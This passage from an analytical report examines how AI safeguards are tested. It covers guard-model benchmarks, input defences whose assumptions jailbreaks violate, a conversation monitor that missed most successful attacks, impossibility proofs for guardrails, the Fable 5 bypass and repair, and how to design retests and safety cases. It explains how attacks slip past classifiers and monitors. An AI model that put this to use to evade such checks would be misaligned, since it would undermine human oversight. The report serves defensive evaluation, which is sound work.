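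Part of the gap for some models comes from the mix of prompts. Roughly 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a permissive guard model gets nearly all harmless prompts right, which raises its score on the public set. Young's totals can be used to estimate detection rates for the harmful prompts alone. ShieldGemma-9B caught about a third of the harmful public prompts and at least 24% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate fell by at most about 9 points. The mix makes almost no difference for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

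Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training, but can't prove it. Overfitting to a familiar style would have the same effect. Young also wrote the new prompts expecting them to be hard, and some of the published examples read like ordinary questions from a supplier or employee. Guard models may have allowed a few of these because they had different rules about what to block, which is a disagreement about policy as much as a missed attack. The study left out commercial safeguards because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing, so the percentages don't apply to them.

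Two guard models also sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A count of misses wouldn't show this failure. A serving stack wouldn't normally show the answer to the user, but it would have no verdict to act on. If the stack treats a missing verdict as permission, the request goes through.

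### Tracing failures to assumptions

Young's study shows that performance can collapse on new attacks, but not exactly why. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) identified the assumption about attacks that each defence relies on and predicted what the data would look like if it were false, before examining the results. They tested six input-side defences on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and collected 13,800 records. The prompts were fluent text whose harmful meaning is spread across the whole request. With no defence, an average of 13.3% succeeded.

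| Defence | What it assumes | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Change random characters in several copies and take the majority result | Small changes break the attack | 15.2% |
| Delete the end of the prompt and check the rest | The attack sits at the end | 13.2% |
| Mask some words and have the model fill them in | Rewriting removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | The attack depends on wording, not meaning | 16.0% |
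| Flag statistically unusual text | Attacks look unnatural | 11.5% |
| Monitor the conversation after each message | Harmful intent becomes visible early enough | 42.1%, in a separate multi-message test |

Several results closely matched predictions. The average success rate was the same at all three depths of prompt deletion. The detector for unusual text flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. Its designers had warned that it was meant for machine-generated strings, so a good result on such strings would have been accurate but no help against these prompts.

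A defence can also make attacks more successful, but the results for Microsoft's Phi-4 are only weak evidence of this. Its attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with random character changes, perhaps because the altered text looked less like the requests the model had learned to refuse. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but the study made 30. Success on Gemma 4 also rose from 0% to 5% under the filter for unusual text, which only blocks requests and so can't create successes. Some of the changes must therefore be variation between runs. The rise for Phi-4 is still a good reason to repeat the test.

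The conversation monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of 2,526 successful attacks. It had stopped 93% of attacks on its designers' benchmark, where the individual messages looked more suspicious. The comparison is imperfect because the original work doesn't fully specify when to stop a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule. They also report false alarms in 15.1% of conversations without a successful attack. Those conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so the figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt honest users. The researchers didn't run the multi-message attacks without the monitor, so the number it prevented is unknown.

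All the success rates depend on an automated judge, Llama Guard 3 8B, which may well have missed some successful attacks. In Young's test, the same model caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts. Judging replies is a different task, however, and three people checked some of the judge's labels.

The attackers in this audit didn't know which defence was in place and didn't try to beat it. The defences failed because existing attacks lacked the property each defence relied on. A tester can look for the same problem with little effort by writing down what a safeguard assumes about attacks and checking whether every attack in the set happens to fit that assumption.

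### How a safeguard can pass and then fail

The table covers the kinds of safeguard in a serving stack, using the same reasoning. M marks a measured result and I marks an inference.

| Safeguard | What a limited set would show | What it would miss | How the failure would appear in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 91.0% correct on public prompts (M, Young) | 33.8% correct on new prompts (M, Young) | Harmful requests get ordinary answers, and the log records a pass (I) |
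| Output classifier | No leaks in 15,000 attacks, for a filter that looks for copied text (M) | The same information in another form (I) | The attacker gets a reply that looks harmless to the classifier (I) |
| Activation probe | Accuracy close to that of costlier classifiers on fixed data (M) | Poor performance on long inputs after training on short ones (M) | Misses cluster in long documents and sessions (I) |
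| Prompt modification | Under 1% success for fragile machine-generated attacks (M, cited by Pratap and colleagues) | No reliable protection against fluent attacks (M, Pratap and colleagues) | Attacks still work, while some honest users get worse answers (I) |
| Steering | Lower success on the targeted requests (I) | Attackers who reword or retry, and damage to neighbouring subjects (I) | Users see unexplained weak answers and blame the model (I) |
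| Fallback | Flagged requests reach the weaker model (I) | Harmful requests that nothing flags, and harmful help from the weaker model (I) | The strong model answers with no notice, or the weaker one gives enough help (I) |
| Log review | 93% of attacks stopped on the designers' benchmark, for a live monitor (M, cited by Pratap and colleagues) | 87.9% of successful attacks raised no alarm (M, Pratap and colleagues) | The account stays open until someone outside reports the harm (I) |

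The measured entries come from particular systems, many of them small or open. They show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in a commercial service. The log review row is based on a monitor that reads conversations as they happen, and reviewers who see a whole session, or several accounts together, may do better than that monitor.

Almost all of the last column is inferred because providers rarely publish how failures were discovered. In most rows, a missed attack produces no visible sign, so whether anyone discovers it depends on who is looking.

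### Errors that nobody reports

Critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard objected that users can't report false positives they don't know about. Attacks that a hidden safeguard misses are also harder to report. With a visible safeguard, a bounty hunter who gets a prohibited answer without a notice knows the safeguard missed the attack and can claim a prize.

If a control is hidden, people trying to break it wouldn't know when they had succeeded, because the reply to a missed attack looks like any other good answer. A lack of recorded errors may therefore mean only that nobody was looking for them, whether they were missed attacks or harmless requests treated as attacks.

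The rule of three gives a way to put numbers on this. If people notice and report each error with probability $d$, no reports at all are consistent, at the 95% level, with as many as

$$\frac{3}{d}$$

errors. Suppose users report 5% of a visible control's errors. Silence then limits the total to about 60. If users report only one in 10,000 of a hidden control's errors, silence is consistent with 30,000. In Kaur's terms, a record that would look equally clean whether the control worked well or badly provides no evidence.

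The most direct evidence against this argument would be that users report errors from visible and hidden controls at similar rates. A provider could test this by deliberately making 200 errors with each kind of control on consenting testers and counting the reports. If the testers reported 60 of the visible errors and 50 of the hidden ones, most of the claimed difference would disappear. Experts who know what the model can normally do might come close to this result.

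The provider's own checks could also replace outside reports. Even when a control is hidden from users, the provider can record every verdict and have people label a random sample. If outside auditors repeated the labelling and found the same error rate, the lack of user complaints would matter much less. It matters most when a provider doesn't sample and treats the lack of complaints as proof that the control works.

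Visible controls have less of an advantage for missed attacks than for false positives. People who get past a visible control for their own purposes don't report it, so a lack of reports can be misleading there too. A visible control may also make more errors, because it may need a wider safety margin. A hidden control with ten unreported errors a month could do less harm than a visible one with 1,000 errors, even if many of those are reported. But the provider has to show that the hidden control makes only ten errors, and a lack of complaints isn't enough to show this.

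### Vassilev's proof

Even perfect reporting would reveal only the bypasses that someone had found. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) attracted attention because it seemed to prove that others always remain. It extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails around AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist, summarised the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

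Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with fixed rules and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof uses a hypothetical checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.

1. The set of prompts that a policy forbids is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer and keep its meaning.
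2. Choose a large number $n$. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than $n$" is true.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts that statement.
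4. This program has a fixed part plus the digits of $n$, which take only about $\log_2 n$ bits. For large $n$, the whole program is much shorter than $n$.
5. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program shorter than $n$ would have printed it, and the accepted statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never prints anything. The checker therefore can't confirm any of these true statements.

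A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

The proof shows that, for any given checker, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot prove. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but that step needs more support than the paper gives it. The unprovable statements are about program length, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a finite rule that no prompt can evade, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that must also let useful requests through.

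*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states that condition explicitly. It proves that no guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A provider can therefore still choose to block some safe programs in order to block all the dangerous ones. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. Like Vassilev's, these results concern what an algorithm can decide in principle.

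NIST's announcement adds that defeating the guardrails is "just a matter of finding" the right prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* similarly describes finding it as the only requirement. For a provider, how hard that prompt is to find is most of what matters. The proof would apply equally to a safeguard that one prompt in 500 defeats and to one that one prompt in $10^{30}$ defeats. An attacker trying prompts at random would need about 500 attempts to defeat the first, while defeating the second would take far longer than the age of the universe, even at a million attempts a second.

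Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding successful prompts. It doesn't bound the effort a search takes, or show how many such prompts exist or whether anyone would think of them. His practical aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He also argues that human language offers effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent, which would keep the required effort low. This is a plausible observation about language, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's results, and testers have to check it.

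The worst case can be far from the usual case. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one, but states that this result gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle arose from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can avoid the problem by using a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and leaving the cases in between undecided.

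*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that some filtering would require an infeasible amount of computing by the defender. None of these papers estimates the resources an attacker would need against a particular service. A tester who reports finding no bypass in 200 expert hours gives the provider information that no theorem could. However, no number of hours could support the claim that no bypass exists.

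## Repairing a bypass, retesting and deciding on release

A provider should expect someone to find a bypass after release. It then has to judge how serious the bypass is, decide whether to keep the model available, repair the safeguard and check the repair. Anthropic did all of this for Claude Fable 5 in about three weeks and disagreed with the US government about the first two steps.

### From release to suspension

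Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after thousands of hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. It expected people to find narrower bypasses. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate such bypasses, even though this hurt its relations with them.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

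Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so, without providing details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

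Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks to find out what the researchers had gained from the bypass. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company also said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, which matters because a comparison with other jailbroken models would be circular. It concluded that the technique had got no further than the safety margin.

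The government thought the bypass had breached the safeguards that kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because none was as capable as Mythos.

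Officials may also have worried that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that the government suspected this. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

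Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and said that Amazon's findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She thought it described ordinary defensive work and that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. She also argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

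Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report weren't dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique would produce on harder targets, because the only tests Anthropic describes used the flaws from the report. A tester could settle this by collecting, say, 40 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, then applying the technique to Fable 5. If Fable 5 found none of them, the 95% upper bound on the technique's success rate would be about 7%, and Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would be much more convincing. If it found 15, the government would have been right to worry, even if the original demonstration was harmless.

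The US testing centre CAISI tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had little reason to flatter the company. But the wording is Anthropic's, and Anthropic doesn't say in its post how long CAISI tested, what access it had or how often its attacks succeeded. The original safeguards had already let Amazon's technique through, so safeguards described this way can still have a bypass.

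A provider can sometimes keep a model available even after a serious bypass. Within hours, the provider can lower a classifier's threshold and send many more cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it trains a fix. It should first check that the lower threshold stops the technique. If it doesn't, and the technique unlocks something dangerous, the provider has a much stronger reason to suspend access.

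### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic trained the new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report, so a high score on that technique mainly shows that the training worked. As Tom's Hardware points out, the classifier targets the reported prompt rather than the model's capabilities. Fable 5 can still find the same flaws, so a variant the classifier misses could work as well as the original.

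Lee and colleagues repaired LADE, their safeguard for a small open model. The repaired version caught nearly all attacks similar to the ones they had added in the repair, but only about half once they adapted the attack to it. A provider therefore has to measure variants separately.

Anthropic also doesn't give a sample size for the 99% figure. By the rule of three, a tester could support it with about 300 attempts if none got through. If three got through, the tester would need about 775. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts could still have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says any information the model provides in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would gain very little, but readers would need to know how Anthropic graded those replies.

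### A retest in four parts

The provider first freezes the repaired version, and the tester sets a limit for each part of the retest before seeing any results.

The tester applies the original technique to targets that the provider didn't use to train the classifier. Otherwise, the classifier may pass the retest by recognising details of the reported examples, such as program names.

**Variants.** People who didn't train the repair should write the variants of the bypass, because its trainers will tend to think of the ones they have already covered. The writers should know what the repair does, and some variants should change the underlying idea as well as the wording. To evaluate how well a provider patches bypasses, Clymer and colleagues suggest making many edited versions of a bypass and giving each to a different red-team member, so that one rare discovery yields many measurements. If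 the provider trains on any of the variants, the tester has to replace them before judging the next version.

Retraining can make a classifier miss attacks it used to stop. To check for this, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same collection of older attacks and looks at the ones where their verdicts differ.

The harmless traffic used for retesting should include routine coding and debugging, with a separate sample of legitimate security work. The provider can let the repaired classifier score live requests without acting on them, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++.

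The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Test set | Old version blocks | Repaired version blocks | Limit set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original technique, 300 new targets | 4% | 100% | At least 99% |
| 200 variants | 6% | 54% | At least 80% |
| 500 older attacks | 96% | 93% | No worse than before |
| 20,000 harmless coding requests | 0.3% | 0.8% | At most 0.5% |

The repair meets only the first limit, yet a provider could truthfully announce that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

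The average for variants may also hide differences between the ideas behind them. If the 200 variants come from ten basic ideas, the classifier might stop nearly every version of five ideas and almost none of the others. An attacker needs only one idea that works, so the tester should report the results for each idea separately.

On the older attacks, the repaired version stops 465 where the old one stopped 480. Suppose it misses 20 that the old version stopped, and stops 5 that the old version missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about four times in 1,000, so the repair has probably made the safeguard somewhat worse at stopping older attacks.

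If the bypass gives attackers something dangerous, the provider might use this repair for a few days while it trains a better one. If the bypass reaches only the safety margin, the provider might reject the repair. The repair would block 100 more harmless requests in every 20,000 and let through older attacks that may be worse, only to stop work that people can do openly with weaker models.

By Anthropic's description, its June repair involved a similar tradeoff, because it made routine coding harder in order to stop replies that the company considered harmless. Anthropic had reasons to accept this, since it needed the government's agreement to restore access and other attackers might have developed the technique further. But if its assessment of the bypass was right, the repair did more to end the dispute than to prevent cyberattacks.

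### Reducing false positives afterwards

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update in September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without a figure from June, outsiders can't tell how much of that reduction reversed the earlier increase.

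Anthropic gave the biology classifier an even wider margin at first, deliberately launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could offer the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

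On August 7 Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier allows, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users should get more help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

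Fewer fallbacks don't by themselves show that a classifier has become more accurate. Suppose the old version sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model, 100 of them restricted, and the new version sends 150, an 85% drop. If the new version still catches all 100 restricted requests, harmless fallbacks have fallen from 900 to 50. If it catches only 70, harmless fallbacks have fallen to 80, but 30 restricted requests now reach Fable 5. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often it misses such requests.

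The four-part retest therefore also suits a safeguard that the provider has loosened. The tester should then spend most of the effort on harmful requests that resemble the newly permitted ones, since the change is most likely to let those through.

### From effort to risk

A provider with all these results still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In June there was no agreed rule for this. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and it later wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

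A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example, which Clymer and colleagues wrote for a hypothetical developer, as one way to connect test results with release decisions. It has five main steps:

1. The developer sets a threshold $T$ for the expected harm that the assistant may add. The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who follow one route to large-scale harm.
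2. Experts write a set of requests that represents the help such a person would want.
3. A red team tries to get the requests answered and records how long it spends getting past the safeguards. Graders compare each answer with the unprotected model's.
4. An "uplift model" turns those times into an estimate of added harm.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below $T$, keeps testing after release, and acts before the risk crosses the threshold.

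The developer tests account bans separately. Members of the main red team keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open another account.

The uplift model assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without otherwise changing what they do. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ days, then

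$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds. The expected harm in a year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from each success, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates $R$ with the guarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the added harm.

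In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each success causes $100 million of damage, and the threshold is $50 million a year. An attacker using the assistant without safeguards makes two requests a day. If getting past the safeguards adds a day to each request, one day's progress takes three days, so a 60-day attempt gets only as far as a 20-day attempt without safeguards.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Unprotected | One extra day per request | Half a day per request |
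|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 240 days | 10 | 2% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.23 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Added harm a year | | | $167 million | $22 million | $54 million |

If the safeguards delay each request by one day, the assistant adds an estimated 0.22 successes (0.45 minus 0.23), or $22 million in harm, and the developer can release it. If a new bypass cuts the delay to half a day, the estimate rises to $54 million and the developer has to act. Because the decision depends heavily on the delay the red team measures, the developer should calculate the added harm across the whole plausible range of delays.

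The weakest assumption is that the time a red team needs is similar to the time real attackers need. Clymer and colleagues support it by requiring testers who are more skilled than novices, have no financial stake in the release, and earn large rewards for success. Testers may also search the internet and buy bypasses on black markets. But attackers can share a bypass privately with people who then need neither skill nor time to use it. If a third of the attackers in the example had a bypass that made the safeguards useless, the added harm would be about $70 million a year, but the estimate based on the red team's results would still be $22 million.

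The safety case also depends on how fast the developer responds. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to finish their projects. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if news of it is public.

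Clymer and colleagues say the parameters are highly uncertain and that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm. A single working exploit may be enough for a cyberattack, and an attacker could use it the same day. For a model like Fable 5, a one-month limit could therefore be much too long for some cybersecurity risks, even if it is reasonable for a project that takes a novice many months.

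### What a test report must contain

A reader can judge a safeguard test only if the report covers nine things. Anthropic's announcement of the June repair shows how much a headline percentage can leave out, though an announcement isn't a full test report and the government may have received much more information.

| Item | What the report should state | What Anthropic's announcement gives |
|---|---|---|
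| Claim | The behaviour that the safeguard prevents, for whom and how reliably | It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| Configuration | Test dates, account type, and versions of the model, classifiers and fallback model | A new classifier for Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | What the testers knew, and their hours, queries, money and accounts | No details for the retest |
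| Attacks | Where they came from, how many there were and whether they could adapt | The reported technique, with no separate result for variants |
| Grading | Who judged the replies, by what criteria, and how often they were wrong | No method |
| Failures | Every successful attack and its severity, including any outside the main claim | A very small fraction of cases, without enough detail to help an attacker |
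| False positives | Separate rates for ordinary users and affected specialists | More in routine coding and debugging, with no rate |
| Secrecy | What testers, graders, users and readers didn't know | No account of what the testers knew |
| Retest triggers | Which events would make the result out of date | A promise of continued updates, with no fixed trigger |

Testers can easily misidentify the configuration when a service uses fallbacks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that before the suspension, even professional testers found it hard to know whether a reply came from a model of Mythos's class or from a weaker version with the same name. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test using harmless academic questions, warns that a provider can change a classifier without changing the model. A report that names only "Claude Fable 5" therefore doesn't identify which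 model version and classifier the testers attacked.

The entry on secrecy should name each group that information was kept from, since the same fact can affect them differently. A safeguard may look stronger if attackers don't know the classifier's threshold, and graders' scores are more reliable when they don't know the experimental condition. If a control is hidden from users, as Fable 5's safeguard against frontier model development was at first, the report should also say who checked for mistakes that users couldn't notice. The provider can keep the prompts behind a working bypass private and still publish their number, the effort they took and what they reached.

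Retest triggers should be verifiable events, such as a new model behind the same classifier, a retrained classifier, a changed threshold or a published bypass. A new fallback model should also trigger a retest. In June, Fable 5's flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August those about biology went to the newer Opus 5. An attacker whose biology requests were all flagged could still have received better answers in August than in June.
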